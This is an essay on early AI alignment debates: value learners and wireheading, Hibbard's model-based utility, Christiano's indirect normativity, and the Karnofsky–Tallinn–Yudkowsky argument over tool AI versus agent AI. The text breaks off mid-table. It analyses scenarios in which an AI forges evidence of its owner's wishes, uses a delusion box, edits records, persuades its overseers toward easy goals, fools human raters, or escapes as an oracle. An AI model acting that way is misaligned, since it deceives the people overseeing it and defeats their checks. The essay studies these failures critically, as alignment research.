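The new term P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given the evidence in the history h. This history includes the future, so when the agent chooses an action, it takes into account what it will learn later.

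Suppose a household machine must tidy an attic. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to a utility function in which the owner wants the space, and 0.4 to one in which the owner wants to keep what is stored there. It can throw everything away (action A), stack it neatly (action B), or ask the owner first, which lowers utility by 1 because it interrupts them.

| Choice | Owner wants the space (0.6) | Owner wants the contents (0.4) | Expected value |
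|---|---|---|---|
| A: throw everything away | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| B: stack it neatly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 5.8 |

The machine asks only because the answer is worth more than the interruption, not because anyone programmed it to be polite or cautious. With these numbers, it keeps asking until it is about 95% sure that the owner wants the space, then throws everything away without asking.

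### Could the machine change the evidence?

In Dewey's design, the programmers must write the value learner's rule for P(U | h). In the attic example, the owner's answer matters only because the rule counts answers as evidence. The rule also has to cover an owner who is joking or has forgotten what is in the boxes. Writing it may be easier than listing everything the owner values, but a mistake in it does the same kind of damage as a mistake in U.

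The rule also determines whether the machine can gain by cheating. Suppose the machine could forge a note from the owner saying "throw it all out", and that doing so would reduce its utility by 1, just as asking the owner does. If the rule treats any such note as genuine, forging one makes the first utility function certain, and the machine expects 10 − 1 = 9, more than the 5.8 it expects from an honest question. If the rule allows for the fact that the machine would have produced the same note whatever the owner wanted, the note is no evidence. The probability stays at 0.6, the best remaining action is to stack the boxes, and the machine has lost 1 unit of utility without gaining anything.

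A simple test for the difference is whether the agent's action changes the average probability of the first function. An honest question moves that probability to 1 six times in ten and to 0 four times in ten, so the average stays at 0.6. The forged note moves it to 1 every time. A well-behaved rule never lets the agent shift the average by its choice of action. Dewey relied on this property, according to the Less Wrong post *value learners and wireheading*. According to the post, the property probably would not survive in a machine whose designers specify a starting utility function and step-by-step instructions for updating it, since such a system can drift in surprising directions, including toward wireheading.

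Later work addressed this problem directly. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) showed when some types of agent have a reason to manipulate the process that gives them their values. He also described an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason, because its design cancels any gain or loss from a change in its values. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats reward as evidence about the right utility function and restricts the agent's actions so that the agent cannot gain by shifting that evidence toward functions that are easy to satisfy.

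These repairs stop the agent from exploiting its own standard of evidence, but they can't correct a mistaken standard. If the programmers wrongly assume that owners always know what is in their attics, the machine can pass the test above and still throw out the family photographs.

### Hibbard's utility functions over a learned model

Dewey's first agent is also vulnerable to a delusion box, because its utility function depends on what the agent does and observes, and the box can falsify observations as well as rewards. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal is to reach some observed state would use the box too.

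Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, based his remedy on an everyday example. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he was content because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. Watching a film on television would give him false observations without changing his beliefs about the dogs. Omohundro had already recommended defining utility by events in the world, and Hibbard showed how to do this for an agent that has to learn what its world contains.

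The agent first looks for the single program q that best explains its history. This is the program with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the history and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favors short programs. The program has internal states, which represent things the agent may not be able to see. Hibbard then defines the utility of a history as

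```
u(h) = Σ  P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)
       z
```

where z is one possible sequence of internal states. The agent thus scores its best estimate of what is really going on.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a switch that holds its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it can predict three of every four positions with certainty and must guess the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent also has a delusion box that can set its sensor to any reading. Because Hibbard's agent is scored on the switch itself, which it can't observe with the box on, using the box would lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves the box off. An agent scored on the sensor reading would use the box to make the reading match its prediction and score 1 every time.

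Hibbard said that two examples do not prove a general result. The agent protects its senses only because it needs them to follow an unpredictable world. In a fully predictable world, it would have no reason to keep observing once it had a correct model. The result also depends on which feature of the world the designers choose. As *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out, a utility function over states of the world can still count the agent's reward, and such a function strongly favors self-delusion.

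The designers have to describe this feature before the agent has learned anything. Hibbard's example is a function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent learns its own model of the world and must then find the parts that correspond to John Smith and to his health. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching would be available but conceded that they might find no match, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The designers supply the matching algorithm, which links evidence to values in this design. If it matched John Smith's health to his medical file, the agent would have a reason to edit the file.

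Hibbard also proved that an agent will not choose to rewrite its own utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program. This result supports Omohundro's claim about goal protection.

### Christiano's indirect normativity

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took a different approach, closer to CEV. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a method for finding out what is good, in place of a description of it. Christiano's method has two steps:

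1. Record one person's behavior in great detail, for example with brain scans, and define the person as the simplest model that fits the record.
2. Imagine the model in a virtual world with unlimited computing power, where it can deliberate for as long as it likes and then outputs a number. The AI's utility is that number.

The simulated person could use the computing power to simulate worlds like ours, find the AI in them, and output a higher number the better it behaves. The AI only has to estimate the result well, without running any of these simulations. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state and impractical to compute exactly, though mathematicians can estimate it very closely.

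Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate solution, or that anyone should run an AI with this goal. The precision was useful because it gave critics something definite to attack, and many did in the Less Wrong discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*.

One reader thought that a person shut in a box for a hundred years to answer a moral question might become resentful and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would begin by building a pleasant place to live and a community to work with. He added that anyone who found infinitely powerful computers in the room would realize that the situation was hypothetical, and that this might change their values, such as how much moral importance they gave to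 people in hypothetical situations. The reader answered that such a person might also put the question off indefinitely in favor of simulated company.

Another worry was how the AI would behave before it had worked out what the person would say. It might seize the Earth's resources to do the calculation. Christiano answered that an AI able to reason as well as we do would already know that torturing people, for instance, would score badly. A commenter replied with a variation on the definition that replaced the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the scans but cannot in practice be turned back into them. This definition still picks out the same person, but the AI can no longer learn from it that the person objects to torture. A goal can therefore be perfectly precise and still give the AI no usable guidance. The hope was that the AI would get that guidance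 by watching real people or asking them, which requires it to recognize that the definition refers to someone like them.

In Christiano's design, the record of the person already exists when the AI starts, so the AI can't tamper with the evidence by deceiving the living person. But it could still influence the simulated one. If the simulated person runs a copy of the AI to see how it behaves, the copy could act in ways that persuade the person to adopt a goal that is easy to satisfy. One commenter suggested letting no information about the AI into the simulation, but Christiano wanted the people inside to be able to study the AI, since that would let them control its behavior in detail.

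The programmers still supply the rule in this design, through their choices about the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the simulated person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but being able to feel it may help them sympathize with others. The programmers have to decide, and a small difference at the start could become a large one after centuries of simulated reflection.

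### What became of the idea

Christiano later moved toward simpler instructions. In a comment under *What is paul-boxing?*, he wrote that other methods had mostly superseded the simulated person. He recommended indirect instructions, such as doing whatever people want and asking them when the time comes.

Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley began developing assistance games in 2016. In these models, a machine tries to maximize a person's utility function without knowing what it is, so it has a reason to ask what the person wants and to accept correction. The designers still have to specify how a person's behavior reveals that person's wishes.

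Companies that train language models on human preferences use a cruder rule, which is that people prefer the better answer. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the model is trained to produce answers that the second program scores highly. A model can therefore also score well with answers that only look better. In a 2017 experiment that Christiano worked on, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had grasped the ball.

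Work on the idealized agents has continued. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from a reward maximizer to agents that maximize a wider class of utility functions over histories, the kind of agent Dewey described first. Some of the programs AIXI considers predict only the beginning of a history, so it is unclear what utility to give the rest. Theorists sometimes interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating it as ignorance. Under either interpretation, the designer still has to supply the utility function.

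## Karnofsky's case for tool AI, 2011 to 2012

Dewey, Hibbard and Christiano were each looking for a goal that a machine could safely act on. In May 2011 Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute, why the machine had to act at all. They discussed the question in a phone call and then over six weeks of emails, which they agreed to make public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

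Karnofsky already took the danger seriously. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good choice for a donor. He preferred projects that expected some tangible result fairly soon, because the results would test the ideas behind them. When he interviewed the institute's staff in early 2011, they told him that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one. Karnofsky (2011) ended the interview by saying that his best next step was probably to talk to Tallinn.

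Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought he disagreed with the institute's supporters mainly about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies a donation. But he and Tallinn argued about how an AGI would work.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the phone call. Tallinn put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they expected that the steps they thought would defuse it were the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky then argued that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself might be dangerous, since the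 machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find the answer or check it.

### The Google Maps AGI

Karnofsky's model was arithmetic. Once people knew how to make a machine add and multiply, machines overtook them almost overnight, without rewriting any of their own code. If researchers came to understand how people turn data into predictions, he argued, they could run the same method on better hardware with more data and get a superhuman predictor in the same way. On 18 May he wrote out the program he had in mind, which he called the Google Maps AGI. Slightly tidied, it looks like this:

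```
utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())
best_utility = minus infinity

for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
    utility = utility_function(outcome)
    if utility > best_utility:
        best_utility = utility
        best_action  = action

report(best_action)
```

- `process_user_input` and `construct_utility_function` work out what the user wants, about as well as a person would, and turn it into a rule for scoring outcomes.
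- `all_possible_actions` is a fixed list of plans, and `data` is a fixed set of information, larger than any person could take in.
- `prediction_function` estimates what would happen if someone carried out a given plan. Karnofsky thought this was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.
- `utility_function` gives the predicted outcome a number. The lines after it keep whichever plan has the highest number so far.
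- `report` displays the winner as Google Maps displays a route. It breaks the plan into parts and shows the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions.

Suppose the mayor of a river town asks how to protect the town from floods without overspending. The first line of the program turns this into a score of one point for each home that stays dry in a large flood, minus one point for each $100,000 spent. The list has three plans.

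| Plan | Homes kept dry | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: raise the levees | 900 | $30 million | 900 − 300 = 600 |
| B: restore the wetland upstream | 700 | $20 million | 700 − 200 = 500 |
| C: cut a channel into the next valley | 1,000 | $15 million | 1,000 − 150 = 850 |

The program scores plan A and stores it as the best plan so far. Plan B scores lower, but plan C scores higher and replaces plan A. The report recommends plan C and predicts that it would take two years of digging, after which the first large flood would leave the town dry but flood a village of 400 homes in the next valley. The mayor had not thought to mention the village. She tells the program to subtract a point for every home that a plan floods, and runs it again. Plan C's score falls to 450, and the new report recommends plan A.

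Tallinn had cited Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump as a warning about badly worded wishes. Karnofsky answered that the story applies to a machine designed to bring about an outcome, whereas a user who dislikes what Google Maps suggests can change the request. The mayor's request was as incomplete as the wish in the story, but she only had to correct it and run the tool again. She could correct it only because the report mentioned the village.

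### A different second step

In his May 2012 essay, Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, given data set D | Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, given data set D |
| Step 2 | Summarize the calculation for the user: what A is, what would probably happen along the way, which other actions score well | Execute A |

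An agent given the mayor's first request would have started digging. The Less Wrong post *Tools versus agents* gives a starker example, in which someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, while a tool lists it as an option that a person can reject.

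Karnofsky thought programmers could make most or all modern software either act on its results or display them. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran as an agent when it spoke its answers, but it could just as easily display its top candidates with a score for each. He expected AGI to work the same way. It seemed to him, though he was not highly confident, that any intelligent system must consider and score its options before it executes one, and that a programmer who can separate those steps can leave out the execution.

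He conceded that some routes to AGI might rule this out, such as copying a human brain into a computer without understanding how it works. But he argued that nobody could give such a copy a carefully designed utility function either, so Friendliness theory would be no more useful there than the tool idea. He challenged the institute to name a kind of AGI whose designers could write its goals by hand but could not replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to display.

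### Why a tool would have no reason to deceive

A program whose utility depended on the mayor adopting its plan would have a motive to deceive, because it would gain by leaving the village out of the report. The Google Maps AGI has no such motive because it applies its scoring rule only to plans for the town, never to its own reports. No line of its code compares an honest report with a misleading one and chooses whichever works better. For this reason, Karnofsky called it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. It could still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong plan first, but he saw no reason to expect it to present the results in a deliberately misleading way.

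He used the same point to separate tools from oracles. On the phone in 2011 he had called his idea "Oracle AI", as others did, but by 2012 he had decided that people used the name for two other things. One was an Unfriendly AI with its own goals, kept in a box, that people hope to control by force. The other was an AI with a utility function designed to make it answer helpfully, which he thought would be about as hard to design as a Friendly AI. He claimed that a tool needs neither the box nor the helpful utility function, because it would not try to escape and is not driven by a utility function.

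Karnofsky complained that the institute's writings skipped over tool AI. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom seemed to him to assume an agent in a box even in their 2012 paper on oracles, which Muehlhauser and Salamon cited.

### Yudkowsky's earlier answer

The closest thing Karnofsky could find to a public discussion of tool AI was an essay from August 2008, *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It took up a suggestion that newcomers kept making, to build an AI that just answers questions and has no goals. Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. To give a superintelligent answer, it has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data, pick one answer out of all the possible ones, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough. Hardly any arrangement of a computer's memory would do these things, so something in the program has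 to steer powerfully toward the few that would.

Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" is not aware of pursuing a goal, even though he wanted to answer, had bought a watch, and had learned as a baby to turn his head and look at things.

Yudkowsky pointed out that forbidding the AI to affect the world except through its answers would not solve this problem, because the AI could not obey the rule. A spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on objects outside the room, and such tiny disturbances can grow until they alter the weather. If every outside effect carries an infinite penalty, the AI incurs it whatever it does, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. A workable rule has to specify which effects count, and he considered writing one a Friendly AI problem in its own right.

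In the comments, Shane Legg, who had defined a measure of intelligence with Hutter the year before, described a machine close to Karnofsky's later proposal. It would take in data, update one enormous probability distribution and halt. People could then look up whatever they wanted to know, such as the probability of one event given another. Legg compared it to a file-compression program running on an absurdly large computer, and said that nothing in it would try to gather information or form subgoals. Another commenter called a similar proposal a tool and compared it to Google.

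Yudkowsky was extremely doubtful that passivity alone could make any superintelligence safe. To predict the world, Legg's machine has to build and run models of whatever the world contains. If someone asks it what a typical Unfriendly AI would do, the model it runs to answer might itself be an Unfriendly AI, which could escape through a flaw in the program or place information where it would tempt the people reading the results.

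Karnofsky found the essay's main argument vague and said it did not address the comparison with ordinary software. Google Maps also steers toward a small target when it picks one good route out of a vast number of bad ones, without acting on anything. He thought the comments had left the matter unresolved. Yudkowsky answered him at length later in 2012.

The comparison with Google Maps is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim as he stated it, since a program can search well and still only display what it finds. But Google Maps doesn't decide what to learn next or rewrite its own code, and both were on Yudkowsky's list. A large part of the argument with Tallinn was about whether a tool-AGI would have to do these things.

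### A goal that nobody has tested

Karnofsky's first objection to the institute was that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly. In this scenario, one hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument, and the institute believed it was airtight. He estimated a probability of over 90% that switching the machine on would still lead to an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI's.

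Karnofsky said he had no tight argument for the figure, but he listed several ways the plan could fail. The programmers might write down their values incorrectly, or write them down correctly and find that the values themselves led to a catastrophe. Even if the goal was sound, the machine's model of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after it had greatly changed its surroundings. According to the institute's own arguments, a small error in any of these could be fatal. His more general reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

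Such a rule could produce Karnofsky's number. If a design has eleven parts that must all be right the first time, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, the design fails about 91% of the time. If each part has a 99% chance, it fails about 10% of the time. His estimate therefore depends on how reliable a theory can be before anyone has tested it, which nobody could measure.

The best evidence Karnofsky offered was a comment about cryptography by Wei Dai on Less Wrong. Wei Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe, and that the proof would later turn out to be wrong or to rely on a faulty definition of safety. Cryptographers still made both mistakes after decades of practice with security proofs, and he expected Friendliness to be much harder to prove. He recommended a review by Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), *Provable Security in the Real World*, which warns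 that attacks outside the scope of a protocol's formal analysis can succeed. He thought proofs that an ordinary algorithm is correct fail less often because people can also test the algorithm by running it and because "correct" is easier to define than "secure". Friendliness seemed to him even harder than security to test and to define.

The institute largely agreed. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) collects examples of the problem:

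- In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice would find the system much easier to break. The proof had not covered that trick.
- In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks.
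- Some attackers never touch the mathematics. They measure a computer's power consumption or radiation while it runs the cipher, and work out the secret from that.
- In 2007 a group of researchers published a new kind of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later another group broke it easily, because there was a mistake in a proof only four pages long.

MIRI concluded that nobody can be 100% certain of a formal definition of friendliness or of the reasoning built on it. It still wanted proofs, because it thought an AGI would certainly fail without them and might succeed with them.

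MIRI also quoted a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky explained what he hoped proofs would do for a machine that rewrites itself many times. If each of 10,000 rewrites has a one in 10,000 chance of damaging the machine's goal, the goal survives all of them only about 37% of the time. But a valid proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, provided the underlying system of logic is consistent. This answers the worry that errors will accumulate as the machine changes, but it does not help if the original goal was wrong, since the machine would then preserve the wrong goal.

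Karnofsky instead proposed using a tool-AGI for the experiments that an agent would not allow. People could ask it what a proposed utility function would lead to, read the predictions, and revise the function before putting it into any agent. He thought a tool might help so much with this work that it would make all earlier Friendliness theory pointless.

### Turning the tool into an agent

Tallinn's most persistent challenge was that a tool would not stay a tool. Anyone could connect it to what he called a trivial "master" program, which in outline needs only a few lines:

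```
repeat:
    plan = tool(goal, data)
    carry out plan
    data = data + whatever happened
```

The tool itself does not change, but the tool and the program querying it together choose actions for their effects and carry them out. Tallinn imagined a master program that repeatedly queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. He thought a malicious user or a simple bug could cause something similar.

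Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop was probably easy, though he wasn't certain it would be enough. He thought a program that could only send packets might achieve less than a healthy, well-funded person could, but agreed that it would probably find a way around this limit, as people had found ways to kill elephants. His main reply was that people generally don't connect software to something that can act unless they are very confident that it's safe. Someone could connect Google Maps to the controls of a car, but he argued that this was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

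His reply concedes that nothing in the tool's code prevents the change, so a tool protects people only as long as they keep using it as a tool. Legg had similarly argued in 2008 that people who read his machine's output might notice that it would predict better if it gathered its own data, make that one small modification, and soon have a machine that was no longer passive.

### What the prediction function hides

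When Karnofsky asked which of his functions was dangerous, Tallinn named `prediction_function`. He said that because it had to be good enough for an AGI, it was "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. He proposed a test for the designer of any seemingly safe oracle. When the oracle is asked a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), the designer should be able to say what prevents its powerful parts from doing damage as they work toward an answer, given that the machine may understand physics better than its makers.

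Karnofsky said this was a reasonable question from someone who feared that an oracle was unsafe, but he did not think it applied to his program. He saw the function as a formula that takes a description of an action and a set of data and returns a prediction. Computers evaluate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world. People can also imagine the results of an action without performing it, and anything that compares several plans must be able to do the same.

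Some critics replied that good predictions need fresh data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its data set as fixed. Programmers might allow it a few simple actions they knew to be safe, such as querying Google's search service. If it needed more data, it could display what it would collect and why, and people could decide whether to allow it. After approving many such requests in one area without trouble, they could drop the review there and keep it elsewhere. A tool could then gain independence gradually, by experiment, without relying on a theory of Friendliness.

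Commenters in the Less Wrong discussion under *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) questioned the formula more closely. One thought the program was very unlikely to already contain a method for every possible question. For a new problem, it would have to write and run new code, and some part of the program would have to decide how many resources that code could use.

Another commenter asked what the function predicts. It could predict what happens if the town digs the channel, or what happens if the mayor reads a report that recommends digging it. In the second case, the program chooses its answers for their effect on its readers, and the commenter concluded that it would be a full-blown agent. Such a program could have a reason to leave the village out of the report.

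Karnofsky clearly meant predicting what would follow from a plan, and his argument about deception holds for that kind of prediction. But "predict the outcome" could also mean predicting what would follow from the predictor's own output. His case therefore depends on designers being able to build a superhuman predictor that does only the first.

### Would developers let it improve itself?

Many of the institute's supporters thought that AGI would almost certainly come from an AI that rewrote its own code, and that this process could only produce an agent. Karnofsky accepted neither claim. He argued that self-improving algorithms had led to few explosive advances in software by then. He also argued that programmers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement, or stop when it reached a chosen level of intelligence, and end up with a better tool.

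Karnofsky had told Tallinn that useful self-improvement would probably arrive too late to matter. A chess program can learn by trial and error because programmers can simulate a chessboard exactly. They can't simulate the whole world, so a program that tries to improve its general intelligence needs some other way to tell good changes from bad ones. He thought anyone who could supply that test would already understand intelligence well enough to build an AGI directly. He also argued that people's ability to predict came from millions of years of trial and error, and that a machine without that time might not find a better method, however clever it was.

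Karnofsky pointed out that the strong chess programs of the day came from people who wrote good algorithms, not from programs that taught themselves from the rules. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules and became far stronger than any human player. This broke the pattern he had cited, though chess was the kind of closed world in which he had said such learning could work.

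Tallinn expected an AGI to find easy improvements, because evolution had built brains out of unsuitable materials and selected them for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking. He thought a machine could follow much longer chains of reasoning than a person, and that it would not have to change itself, since writing a second AGI would have the same effect.

He also doubted that developers would set such a resource loose to rewrite itself. Software teams are always looking for good programmers, and an early AGI would be one. They already use compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine, to build new versions of the same compilers. Karnofsky agreed that teams would use their tool in clearly safe ways, such as asking it for improvements and then considering them. But he thought its owner would have more urgent requests, such as medical cures or, if unscrupulous,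 superweapons, and that even a week's lead would leave enough time to use the answers.

People who ask a tool AI for improvements and consider them stay in charge only as long as they understand its proposals. A Less Wrong commenter objected that the danger lay in this process, because people might fail to screen out an unsafe improvement.

### Rivals and misuse

Tallinn's remaining challenge was about competition between groups that had tools of this kind. Each group would want the best predictions and the least idle time, including time its tool spent waiting for a person, and each would have a reason to sabotage the others. The easiest way to save time is to stop asking for human approval, which turns the tool into an agent.

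Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would be strong, especially toward sabotage. But he thought it very unlikely that several reckless groups would reach this stage at the same time. The first reckless owner to switch on a tool would probably win by asking it how to take control of the world, with or without self-improvement. An owner who had read the institute's warnings would be especially unwilling to let the machine act on its own.

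In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky addressed the more general claim that people would build agents to outrun other teams. He argued that anyone who did so would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it is dangerous to let a computer act before you are very sure of what it will do. Such a person would probably ignore Friendliness theory too, since applying it would slow the project down. He therefore saw the remedy as security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

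This is a good argument against relying on theory to restrain a reckless programmer. It is weaker against Tallinn's version, in which the pressure also affects careful groups, who might remove one human check at a time as their rivals caught up.

Tallinn thought the tool was unsafe because the risk of misuse, through malice or a bug, was too high. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, but he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks and balances. They disagreed about whether the institute could help. Karnofsky thought a greedy user would make no use of its research. Tallinn thought the research could still make it more likely that careful people built the first AGI, or that they built a Friendly AI before anyone had such a tool.

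### Below 10%, and probably below 1%

By late June, Karnofsky and Tallinn had narrowed their dispute to a probability. Tallinn accepted that a Google Maps AGI was possible, as an asteroid strike is possible. He summed up Karnofsky's position as a belief, held with at least 99% confidence, that three things would all turn out to be true, barring some unrelated disaster:

1. The first AGI will be a Google Maps AGI.
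2. It will have no harmful side effects, such as seizing extra resources or giving manipulative answers.
3. Nobody will use it to create another kind of AGI.

Tallinn agreed that the institute's work would seem to have very little value to anyone who believed this. He put the probability that all three conditions hold below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% once he considered the other evidence. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for the combined probability to reach 99%. At 46% each, the combined probability is just under 10%, and at 21% each it is just under 1%.

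Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for now. He did expect most forms of AGI to resemble Google Maps, because he thought nearly all existing software did. But he thought it more likely that narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI appeared, or that the discussion would seem silly in 50 years for reasons nobody could foresee. The point about narrow AI became his third objection in 2012.

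He also objected to counting conditions, because almost any prediction can be rewritten as a long list of them. He thought the scenario in which the institute's work proved useful was the one that required too many questionable things to be true at once.

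## The replies to Karnofsky in 2012

Yudkowsky answered in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, to which Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman contributed. He wrote almost entirely about tools and agents and left Karnofsky's other objections to his colleagues. He made four claims:

1. Building a safe tool takes nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent.
2. A tool has dangers that a plain-English description of it hides.
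3. Tool AI was not an obvious idea, so the institute had not been negligent in leaving it undiscussed.
4. The world needs full-time specialists to judge which designs are safer.

### Would a tool need different experts?

Karnofsky thought a tool-AGI might make all earlier Friendliness theory pointless, and Tallinn had not disputed that Friendly AI skills would be useless to the builders of a Google Maps AGI. Yudkowsky argued that the skills would be useful. He used "Friendly AI programmer" to mean someone who can read the mathematics of a design and see what the machine would do. Such a person can see from Hutter's equation for AIXI that AIXI would try to take control of its reward channel. The equation also treats AIXI as separate from its environment, so AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head.

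A tool raises similar problems because it too needs a model of the world, and its designers must make sure it can find "the user" in that model. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who optimizes sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company. If the tool never rewrote itself, its designers could skip the problems of self-modification, but he counted those as only one part of the work.

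Yudkowsky offered one story as a case where exact mathematics had settled a disagreement. He wrote that Hutter, after some discussion with the institute's staff, had realized that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. When a reader asked Hutter about this, he replied that he had never said so and that these were mainly open questions. Yudkowsky told the reader to post the denial, and said that either he or Hutter might have misremembered. He recalled Hutter responding to the worry with a version of AIXI that gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next few seconds, and so stays in its box pressing its button. The argument about reward maximizers doesn't depend on Hutter's agreement, but by his account the mathematics had not settled the disagreement.

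In August Karnofsky answered that the tool approach resembles ordinary software development. He argued that if it works, the safety of AGI will depend mainly on how carefully its developers do that work, and that it was unclear what a separate team of Friendliness specialists would add. The specialists' skills could still be useful, but the developers might acquire them without the institute.

### The search matters as well as the goal

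Karnofsky's program scores every action on a list and reports the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps does not check every route, and that a planner for general problems could not come close to checking every plan. To design a route planner, he would start with a standard method called A* (pronounced "A star"). A* keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest total of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. If the estimates are never too high, A* finds the shortest route.

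When A* is too slow, programmers can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by some number, such as 2. This favors routes that already seem close to the destination. The program usually finishes sooner, but with a weight of 2 it guarantees only that its route is at most twice as long as the shortest. Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel:

| Route | Minutes to the crossing | Estimated minutes after it | Actual minutes after it | A* score | Weighted A* score |
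|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 2 × 20 = 50 |
| Tunnel | 20 | 12 | 14 | 20 + 12 = 32 | 20 + 2 × 12 = 44 |

A* extends the bridge route first and returns it, at 30 minutes. Weighted A* extends the tunnel route first, finds that it takes 34 minutes, and stops there because 34 is less than the bridge's score of 50. Both programs have the same goal and can calculate the exact time of any route they examine, but they recommend different routes because they search differently.

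Yudkowsky's harder example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a series of turns does to a cube, but there is no perfect way to measure how many turns separate two positions. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that can solve any position in at most 20. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. A planner for general problems would probably not find the best plan either. If it found a good one, which one it found would depend on which plans its methods could most easily produce. So even if the mayor of the river town checked her stated goal carefully, she could have checked only part of what determined the answer.

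The cube also counts against Karnofsky's idea that researchers could get a superhuman predictor by running the human method on better hardware. People's innate planning ability isn't enough to find 20-move solutions, so they studied the structure of the puzzle and wrote a program that works differently from a brain. To beat the best human solutions, a tool would have to do original computer science and write its own code. One commenter wrote that a system that does long research and writes programs for its own internal experiments seems far more effective than a chess program with a fixed search, but also potentially far riskier.

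Yudkowsky called four parts of Karnofsky's pseudocode "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they work. They were understanding the user, modeling the world, planning without trying every option, and explaining the plan. Tallinn had concentrated on the prediction function, which models the world. An agent needs the first three parts as much as a tool does, so those gaps support Yudkowsky's claim about shared expertise but don't make a tool worse than an agent. A tool depends much more on explaining the plan, because its safety rests on people reading it before they act.

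### The explanation problem

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. An AI planner might similarly report that a DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, when nobody could independently check that the protein would even fold into the predicted shape.

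Yudkowsky expected that after the program had given a dozen answers that people had to take on faith, its designers would require its plans to be understandable. To meet that requirement, the program would have to predict how people would react to different reports, and the designers would have to decide which reaction counted as success.

| The program picks the report that leads to | A report that could score well | What goes wrong |
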